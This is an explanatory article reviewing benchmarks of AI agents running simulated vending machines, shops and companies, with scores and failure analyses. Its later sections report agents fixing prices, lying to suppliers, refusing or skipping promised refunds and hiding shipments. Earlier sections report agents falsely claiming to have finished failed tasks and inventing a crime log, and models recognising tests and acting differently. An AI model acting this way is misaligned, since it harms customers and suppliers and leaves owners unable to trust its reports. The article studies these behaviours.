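The experimenters gave each model a list that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the experimenters supplied the plan by choosing the words, so a wrong total could only come from a mistake in carrying out the plan.

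Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce that result, but accuracy fell as the run went on.

The growing length of the conversation and the models' own earlier mistakes were both plausible causes of their later errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether the model did the new addition at turn 100 correctly, even if the total it had inherited was wrong.

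The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, so length alone mattered little for them. But all the models that answered directly, whatever their size, made more errors when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The researchers also found the effect in more realistic tests, including a simulated shopping website.

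Qwen3 models did not have this problem when reasoning was switched on, meaning that they wrote out intermediate work before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history, and their written work didn't refer to the earlier answers. Deleting the old turns helped the models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers solved only part of the problem.

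Reasoning also made much longer runs possible. In another version of the task, a model received many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed six words at most. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If an error is equally likely at every step, Claude made about one error per 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about one per 9,800.

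This is probably the best experimental support for the optimists. An agent that sustained a rate of one error in 9,800 decisions would make one error every eight months in a shop with 40 decisions a day. But adding up numbers is much easier than dealing with suppliers, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Reasoning also doesn't stop an earlier mistake from spoiling later work that depends on it. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) had models analyse data over long sessions and sorted their failures by cause. The length of the session, rather than bad code or bad statistics, accounted for between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures. In the largest group of these, the model did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result, while forgetting was a smaller problem.

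Interruptions can also cause errors in long runs. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the Qwen3 models again, this time inserting blocks of text into a long, repetitive task. The blocks did far more damage to a counter that the model updated at every step than to its handling of individual items. Customers interrupt a shopkeeper all day, so the stock count should be in ordinary software, which developers already know how to set up, and not in the agent's own running text.

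### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

If small gains in accuracy lengthen runs as much as Sinha and colleagues argue, newer models should be much more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, looked for this improvement in 15 models released over two years, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an audit had found errors in them. Each model tried each task five times.

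The overall score is the average of three others. Consistency measures whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions and cost about the same. Robustness measures how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools break, data arrive in a different format or someone rewords the request. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence in its work matches the results.

The overall score rose only slightly in 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, although accuracy improved substantially. Most models still performed well when tools broke or data was rearranged, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. On τ-bench, the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a shop owner would notice quickly. Recent models committed fewer violations overall.

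Sceptics can reasonably cite this study, but part of the result follows from how it defines reliability. It scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails all five attempts therefore scores a perfect 1, while a better model that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36, even though any owner would prefer it. The robustness scores also had little room to rise, because most models were already near the maximum for broken tools and changed formats. In the study's online results (Princeton's *Agent*), GPT-5.5 scores 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness on the two benchmarks, and 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency.

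Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy, arguing that a capable model is necessarily reliable only as its accuracy approaches 100%. Below that, accuracy alone can't tell an owner whether the failures are predictable, which is a good reason to measure consistency separately. For deciding whether a shop would survive, pass^k seems more useful because it counts only repeated success.

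*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but when they answered each variant four times, they got all 16 answers right in an average of 85.8% of the groups. People also made mistakes. Individuals working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

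The best models now appear to make fewer slips than people on small tasks like these. The comparison is imperfect, because each person answered a question only once and the researchers had picked questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong. Vision accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. An agent that counts stock through a camera might therefore need more supervision than one that reads a spreadsheet.

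### From a test to a shop

An agent can have a perfect record on one of these tests and still do poorly in a shop. An agent with a 97% chance of handling a certain request has a 54% chance of getting through 20 test attempts without a failure. If ten customers a day make that request, the agent will fail one of them about every three days. Many of these failures would be harmless, but even a few harmful ones could keep the agent from meeting the standard of three months without a rescue.

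The tests are also short. τ-bench stops an agent after 30 actions, and the retail tasks used by Li and colleagues take an average of 4.4 actions. An agent can do them without keeping notes for next week or remembering what it promised another customer. The customers in Li and colleagues' tests are cooperative and stick to one goal, so none of them persistently makes unreasonable demands, such as asking for $50,000 of store credit. Like METR's tasks, these leave out the messier decisions that a program can't grade.

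Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, with no sign of failure in its messages or actions. According to Toloka, models other than GPT reported finishing the task in 28 to 45% of their failed runs. An owner who relied on such reports would underestimate how often the shop needed rescuing.

Researchers normally restore the database before each attempt so that one attempt doesn't affect the next. A shop has no such reset. If the agent orders 400 cans by mistake on Tuesday, it has less money and shelf space on Wednesday, and it may have to explain to the supplier why it wants to return them. Only a test that leaves the agent running the same business for months can measure how well it copes with the consequences of its mistakes.

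## A simulated vending machine run for a year

In February 2025, Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine without help for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson chose a vending machine because each part of the job is easy. If an agent can write an order and set a sensible price but has still ruined the business by day 100, it probably lacks long-term coherence rather than any particular skill.

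### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It can search the web, read and send email, check its bank balance and see what is in storage. It can't touch the machine, so a second AI agent plays the part of a human helper, who fills the slots, collects the cash, changes the prices and counts what is left.

To get stock, the agent looks up wholesalers and emails them. The wholesalers are real companies, but GPT-4o writes their replies, using information about them from the web. An order must include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and a billing account number. The goods reach storage a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they do. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what it has sold.

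A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the number of units that would sell per day at that price, and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. If a can of soda has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5, charging $2.20 (10% more) reduces sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, the month and the weather. A sunny weekend in June might multiply sales by 1.4, giving 11.9 cans, and a rainy Monday in February by 0.6, giving 5.1. A good variety of products increases sales, but too many options can cut them by up to half. The program then adds random noise, rounds the result and caps sales at the machine's stock. The agent isn't shown any of these numbers and has to infer what customers want from its sales.

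A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold goods at their wholesale price. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), although a run uses about 25 million. It can save anything else in notes and databases. If it stops acting, the program sends a standard message telling it to continue its mission, but nobody corrects its decisions.

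### Good averages and terrible runs

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person do the task once, for five hours, using the same tools through a chat window.

| Player | Average net worth at the end | Lowest net worth in any run | Fewest items sold in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
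| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst one. o3-mini made a profit in four, so an owner who couldn't afford to lose $500 might have preferred it. In its best run, Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human player missed.

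The lowest scores also look better than they should. Simulated time passes only when the agent acts, so an agent that breaks down early stops paying the fee and keeps most of its $500.

The human score is a weak basis for comparison. The player had never seen the task before and got through only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini lasted up to 222. The player's profit was $344, or about $5 a day. Afterwards, the player thought going bankrupt would be very unlikely however often they tried. Backlund and Petersson therefore expect more consistent results from people than from models. That is probably right, but so far the evidence is one player's opinion of their own play.

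### How the agents broke down

Most of the breakdowns started when an agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. Each order confirmation gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent tells its helper to fill the machine, but the goods may not arrive until later in the day, so the helper reports an error. The problem would have solved itself, but the agents went looking for a cause instead of waiting or checking again in the afternoon, as a person would.

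In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent responded to the failed restocking by searching for a support team that didn't exist, announcing a critical system failure and declaring the business closed. It had also misread the rules and expected to fail after ten days without a sale. When the $2 fee continued, the agent reported it to the FBI's internet crime centre as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". By its own count it had lost $24 and still had $476, plenty to buy more stock. It answered later reminders by insisting that the business was dead, then by inventing a crime log, and eventually stopped answering.

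Other models failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini kept writing that it was moving on to the next day instead of using the command to do so, and it never managed to use a command again in about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused its supplier of keeping its money, having checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second, and finally demanded $30,926.50.

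One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered by accident. It gave up early and sent hundreds of useless replies, then began to write a story about an agent in its own position. In the story, the agent checked its inbox and noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. Gemini then filled the machine and made some sales.

An agent that misreads a delivery date loses a few hours of sales if it checks again. These agents lost the whole business because they treated their first explanation as a fact and based their later decisions on it.

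### Did the agents simply forget?

Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling, even though they could see only a small part of their own history. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token memory filled up, and found almost no correlation across nine models (0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full on day 51, but it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory would have filled.

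They also ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse.

This evidence is limited, because nine averages can't establish much and the memory comparison used one small model. But the transcripts support the same conclusion. The agents still had the recent delivery emails and error messages, but misinterpreted them. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found could also explain why more memory didn't help, although nobody tested that here. A longer history keeps more of an agent's confused messages in its context.

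The agents also made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries, including whether the day had been good, but never looked them up. The human player kept more useful notes, recording suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

### Version 2: a full year with difficult suppliers

In November 2025, Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version based partly on its experience with real machines in offices. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now has to operate for 365 days unless it goes bankrupt. Only the final bank balance counts, so money spent on stock that is still unsold at the end is lost.

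Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent by quoting absurd prices or by attracting it with one offer and then substituting a worse one. Even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to haggle. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders, but its instructions warn that the company will provide no help.

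A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. The small shop with 40 decisions a day would make that many decisions in two and a half to five months. A simulated year therefore involves roughly as much activity as the three months that seem a sensible minimum for a real shop, though the simulated work is simpler.

Andon Labs runs each model at least five times and publishes the average. These are the successive high scores:

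| Model | Reported by | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

The Gemini 4 Carbon figure comes from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The small increase from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 could be luck, because Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average a margin of $2,094 either way. The rest of the increase is too large to be luck.

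When Opus 4.6 set its record, Andon Labs wrote that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. Opus 4.6 stood out for negotiating, setting prices and building a network of suppliers. It was also the first model Andon Labs had seen consult its own notes to check which suppliers were good. A year earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had filled its notepad and ignored it.

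The spread between runs supports this. Andon Labs lists GPT-6 Astra's balance as $15,515 ± $1,074. Single runs typically differed from the average by about 7% if the margin is their spread, or by about 15% if it is the uncertainty of the average. In either case, Astra can't have had a run like the one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing.

The improvement in this simulation is strong evidence for the view that an AI system could reliably run a shop in 2027. In early 2025, every model had some runs that collapsed within months. By late 2026, the best models were finishing profitable simulated years without rescue.

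Five runs are very few. An agent that failed one year in five would get through five runs without a failure about a third of the time. Showing that the success rate is above 90% would take about 29 successes in a row. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra at $810, so 29 runs would cost about $23,500. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, costs $104 a run, so the same test would cost about $3,000. That seems a worthwhile expense for a company that wants to sell AI shopkeepers.

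### When a newer model does worse

Upgrades within a model family have lowered performance on Vending-Bench 2 several times, whereas Toloka found only one such case on its business workflows. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) rated that model, released in May 2026, "much worse" than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In a post collected by Backlist, an Andon Labs founder pointed to the model's weakness against adversarial agents, which Anthropic had already reported. That weakness would lose money in a simulation with many dishonest suppliers.

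Claude Fable 5 followed in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it earned less than Opus 4.7 however much reasoning it was allowed to do. Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422 in September, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro ten months earlier. Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, which was also less than Opus 5, although the difference is within Opus 5's margin.

In the latest example, Fable 5.2, whose name was on the counter of a real shop, Andon Market, in December, averaged $9,628 and came twelfth. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, negotiated weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things.

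On average, none of these models went bankrupt, and turning $500 into $9,628 is a good year for a vending machine. The declines matter more to an owner planning ahead, because a better score on general tests doesn't guarantee better buying. An owner who depends on a model would want to test the next one before switching.

### Where the $63,000 comes from

Even the record balance is well below what Andon Labs thinks is possible. The company calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, which is $62,212, or about $63,000 with the original $500. The other 63 days are presumably for finding suppliers and learning what sells. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is 26% of the estimate, and its profit averages about $44 a day over the full year.

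The $63,000 is a calculation by the people who designed the simulation, not a record of what any human player earned. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* therefore goes too far when it describes the figure as the result of "a strong human strategy" and concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. The designers know what a good strategy looks like because they know how demand works, whereas a player has to find out by trial and error and loses money on mistakes.

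By a rough calculation, the estimate is demanding. If each item earns a profit of $1.50, making $206 a day takes about 137 sales. The person who played the original version sold about five items a day. The two versions differ, and a practised player would surely do better than a beginner with five hours, but it isn't obvious that an ordinary shopkeeper would get close to $63,000.

The estimate is more useful as a measure of how much room for improvement is left. Andon Labs thinks the models now lack analytical skill more than coherence. An agent could, for instance, try three prices for the same drink in comparable weeks and work out which earns the most. An agent that never does this will run a stable shop with mediocre profits. That would meet the standard of three months without a rescue, but the landlord might still let the space to a neighbouring shop that offered more rent.

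### Competition and cartels

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. The results are better evidence of what an agent will do to make money than of whether it can keep a business going.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to fix prices, according to Claude World, a website about the Claude models. In a run without competitors, it got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it also bought from others. It promised refunds that it didn't pay, and in its review of the year it listed avoiding refunds as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

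A July 2026 contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 illustrated why cartels are unstable. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 and made its machine the cheapest.

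Opus 5 did this sort of thing more often. It made price-fixing deals while secretly charging less, and broke 11 agreements in all, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). That article and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both mistake Opus 5's average when playing alone, $11,182, for a winning score in the contest. TechFeed reports that Sol won the contest with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

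Andon Labs has the most data on Fable 5. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs is a small sample, the company ran 24 more in a separate business simulation of its own. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, which would worry an owner regardless of how the other model behaved, and Opus 4.8 formed them in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive.

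Part of the explanation is that Fable 5 sent its competitors about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. The share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high. Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

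The next round brought less collusion, but still a lot of lying to suppliers. Andon Labs reported in September that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. However, Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

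GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before, and kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

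Agents don't need these tactics to do well. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its tactics clean, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman had an interest in saying so, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model in September, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Honesty may reduce some models' earnings, since the better-behaved Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor, but being easy to cheat would explain that just as well.

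Some of this misconduct would matter more than the rest in a real shop. Many human buyers bluff about a rival's prices, but price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and one discovered cartel could cost an owner far more than a year's profit. Refusing refunds would drive away regular customers, but the simulation's original demand formula has no term for reputation. Unless Andon Labs has added one, an agent can cheat customers without losing later sales.

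### "Whatever it takes"

The instructions encourage some of this behaviour. They tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, which is the only thing it is judged on. In the version of the Arena that Andon Labs used for Claude Mythos Preview, they also said that less profitable agents would be shut down, according to a summary of that model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests. Deception is an accepted part of games such as Diplomacy and poker, and a model could reasonably take a simulation with these rules for the same kind of game.

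The reply is that a model is supposed to bring its own standards to the job. A shop owner in a hurry might type "whatever it takes" without meaning that the agent should break the law. I find this partly convincing, because models with much the same instructions behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel, while Opus 5 took part in one in every game. The wording can't explain that difference, but it may explain a good part of the misconduct overall. Repeating the runs with one added sentence telling the agent to obey the law and treat customers honestly would test this.

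A harder problem is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that is why it cheated, it might behave better with real customers. But an agent that cheats whenever it decides that nobody real will suffer will harm real people if it ever gets that wrong.

Fable 5.2 went further and recalled the original Vending-Bench paper. 新智元 quotes its recollection that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, which are the three hidden numbers in the demand formula. It also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, that complaints were test questions and that the companies it dealt with were fake. Many of these suspicions were correct. Andon Labs thinks the suspicions made the agent too cautious, but says this explains only part of the poor result.

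This sort of awareness seems to be growing. Anthropic examines transcripts of its own safety tests for signs that a model internally treated the situation as a test and acted on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Those tests did not involve vending machines, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changes what the model does.

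If an agent recognizes that Vending-Bench is a simulation, its results could change in either direction. Knowing the demand formula should help it set prices, but suspecting every supplier of being a trap costs it money. It may cheat more because the victims aren't real, or less because it expects someone to read the transcript. A score of $16,484 is therefore not a direct estimate of what the same model would earn from a real machine.

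Real businesses are also harder for reasons unrelated to awareness. The simulation records every delivery correctly, so the agent can rely on its stock figures. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test with real money, published by Andon Labs in December 2026, in which agents started 15 small online businesses and all of them lost money. Three days is too short to judge a new business, but the simulated machine is unusually easy to make profitable. An agent that has learned how one well-known simulation works may also do worse in another with different rules, such as a supermarket where food spoils.

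## Simulated supermarkets, online shops and companies

Vending-Bench simulates one small vending machine, and a single company designed and runs the test. Other groups have since built simulations with more products, slower feedback or more sites. Recent models usually make money in these too, but a simple hand-written rule often makes more.

### A supermarket with rent to pay

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of one supermarket. Its 96 products and their demand come from the sales records of Dominick's, a former Chicago chain. Each day the agent can look up sales, reviews, returns and supplier terms, set prices and order stock. The run ends if the shop fails to pay its rent five days in a row.

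The easiest version has five product categories, a starting budget of 10,000 and daily rent of 250. An agent that did nothing could pay rent for 40 days and would go bankrupt on about day 45. The models, most of them from late 2025, did little better.

Zhang and colleagues used this version to compare frameworks, the part of the scaffold that determines when a model plans, acts and reviews its work. They had already excluded ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, because its runs tended to end early. In Plan-and-Act, the agent draws up a plan and then carries it out. In Reflection, it reviews its work, either after every action or once a day. In the team's own design, Evolving Strategy & Execution, the agent spends the first part of each day studying the records. It may revise a standing strategy during this time, but can't order anything or change a price. It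 must follow that strategy for the rest of the day.

| Framework | GLM-4.6 | Kimi K2 | GPT-5.2 | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving Strategy & Execution | 52 | 54 | 81 | 63 |
| Reflection once a day | 55 | 58 | 64 | 59 |
| Plan-and-Act | 48 | 49 | 64 | 54 |
| Reflection after every action | 52 | 52 | 56 | 53 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their own design works best, but the evidence for this is weak. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 both lasted longer and earned slightly more per day with daily reflection than with the new design. The new design's lead comes entirely from GPT-5.2, whose average run length equals its longest run under each of the four frameworks. Repeated runs are unlikely to all end on the same day, so each of these figures may come from a single run. The table better supports the more modest conclusion that daily reflection beats reflection after every action.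 This held for all three models, and it makes sense in a shop, where little can be learned from one order.

A policy that the researchers wrote by hand survived all 180 days. It had access to parts of the simulation that the agents did not, so its survival proves only that the shop is viable.

The next version has more money, a higher rent and all 20 product categories, which make the shop four times as varied. The hand-written policy sold 35 different products a day, up from nine. Most agents still sold only a few. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from five to seven, and GLM-4.6 from five to three. Gemini 3 Flash sold the widest range of any model, going from nine to 14.

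The agents also looked at little of the information available. On average, they checked stock levels for their chosen products on 95% of days, but current selling prices on only 44% and recent customer reviews on 13%. Models that read the reviews more often tended to sell more. Some agents planned around nonexistent products or ordered negative quantities. Ordinary software could reject such orders, but it couldn't make an agent consider the other 15 categories.

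### Selling online when bad news comes late

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on an online shop that holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from a wholesaler, who ships it. The agent chooses up to 50 products at a time from 98,843 real listings on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site, and sets the prices. It can act every 12 hours for 365 days. The shop pays the wholesaler immediately but receives the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late, so an agent may sell dozens more faulty kettles before it learns of the fault.

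Eight models each ran the shop three times under each of two frameworks, making 48 runs. The frameworks were ReAct and Hermes, which adds memory, planning, reusable skills and the ability to run code. The shops started with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit, and every combination of model and framework at least doubled that on average. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with 59,460 yuan. Three people who had never run an online shop averaged 217,610 yuan.

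The people won because they sold much more, 9,442 orders to Qwen3.7-Max's 1,929. Their profit margin was 35%, lower than most of the models', and about one order in eight went wrong, which is typical of the models. Even in their least active 30 days, the people used every chance to act, while Qwen3.7-Max used 22%. As winter approached, the people moved into products that were in demand more consistently than the agents did. Three people are a small sample, but this is much better evidence about human performance than the single beginner on the original vending machine.

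The most common failure was this gradual loss of activity, sometimes caused by a false belief. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its shop couldn't recover, and it did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and cut its range from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the last day and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days to go. If an agent saves a belief like this in its notes, the belief will look like an established fact each time the agent rereads them.

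Hermes still raised final assets by 53% on average and nearly tripled them for Qwen3.7-Max, although Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse with it. But the Qwen3.7-Max runs with Hermes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average. GPT-5.6 Sol with plain ReAct averaged 40,890 yuan with a standard deviation of only 3%, and many owners would choose it for that consistency.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents against dishonest suppliers, with about a quarter of its 576 suppliers being fraudulent. Agents start with 100,000 yuan and run up to four online shops for a simulated year. The researchers ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol increased its money 14-fold on average. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, including two in which GPT-5.5 failed on day 17, before it had received any money from its sales.

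Sol succeeded even though 18% of its spending on stock went to fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 0.1% of its stock money with such suppliers but finished with less than a fifth of Sol's assets. Agents also bought repeatedly from suppliers that cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a product that the agent bought from the same supplier more than once.

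Most agents also did not get better at buying from honest suppliers. Fan and colleagues compared what an agent paid for a repeat order with the lowest price it had already got from that supplier for the same item. For 16 of the 18 models, the result was worse than if the agent's own prices had come in random order. The exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Alibaba's Qwen team led the study, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the Qwen result using the public code.

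### Twenty vending machines and one warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave an agent 20 vending machines in factories, universities, homes, offices and leisure venues. The agent had 180 days, 40,000 yuan and a choice of 1,372 products. All the stock went through one warehouse, and the agent had to decide which machines got it. Sending someone to a machine cost 35 yuan a day, however much work they did there, and old stock expired. Five models ran the business three times each.

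The team also wrote a rule based on textbook stock control. It estimates demand from the past 30 days, restocks each site weekly, drops products that sell badly and tries small price changes. It uses only information that the agents can see.

| Operator | Average final assets (yuan) | Standard deviation (yuan) | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 34,000 | 89% |
| Hand-written rule | 211,000 | 2,000 | 65% |
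| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 17,000 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 27,000 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11,000 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42,000 | 42% |

All 15 runs made a profit. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the rule, and it did so in every run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, partly because it put so little in its machines. On an average day, a quarter of them were empty, although it often had suitable products in the warehouse.

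*AutoVend* always has 20 sites, so it doesn't test whether an agent that copes with two machines would struggle with 20. *RetailBench*'s step from five to 20 product categories is closer to a test of growth. *AutoVend* does measure how well an agent divides its products among the sites. At six points in each run, the researchers took the product ranges the agent had chosen and calculated the best way to assign them to the machines. GPT-6.1 Sol's arrangement was 7% worse than the best one, compared with 2.6% for the rule. DeepSeek and Kimi had little to gain from rearranging their products, but mainly because they had chosen poor ones.

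The agents did not clearly improve over time either. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly per day in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. DeepSeek earned more from sales in the later period but spent most of the gain on storage and visits. The comparison is rough because the first period includes the Chinese New Year holiday and the second falls in May and June, so demand may have changed as much as the agents did.

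The run histories contain clearer evidence of failure to learn. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put four units of a product in each of four machines when it had only three units in total. It corrected the mistake at once, then made the same four requests on day 168. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some weren't selling at all. It ordered 80 more units of one of the unsold products when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse.

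### Five hundred days running a start-up

Running a software company is less like keeping a shop, but it tests how an agent handles spending that takes months to recoup. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents $1 million and a fictional company with no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with corporate clients for 500 days. It does this by writing Python programs, which can search the company's records or change hundreds of discounts at once.

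The researchers ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, the most common failure. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5's best run reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's $2.4 million. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. On the June 2026 project page, Chen and colleagues noted that one Fable 5 run had stopped because of a refusal, and that Opus 4.8 had handled some requests in the other two. If the later figures above include those runs, Opus 4.8 contributed to Fable 5's results.

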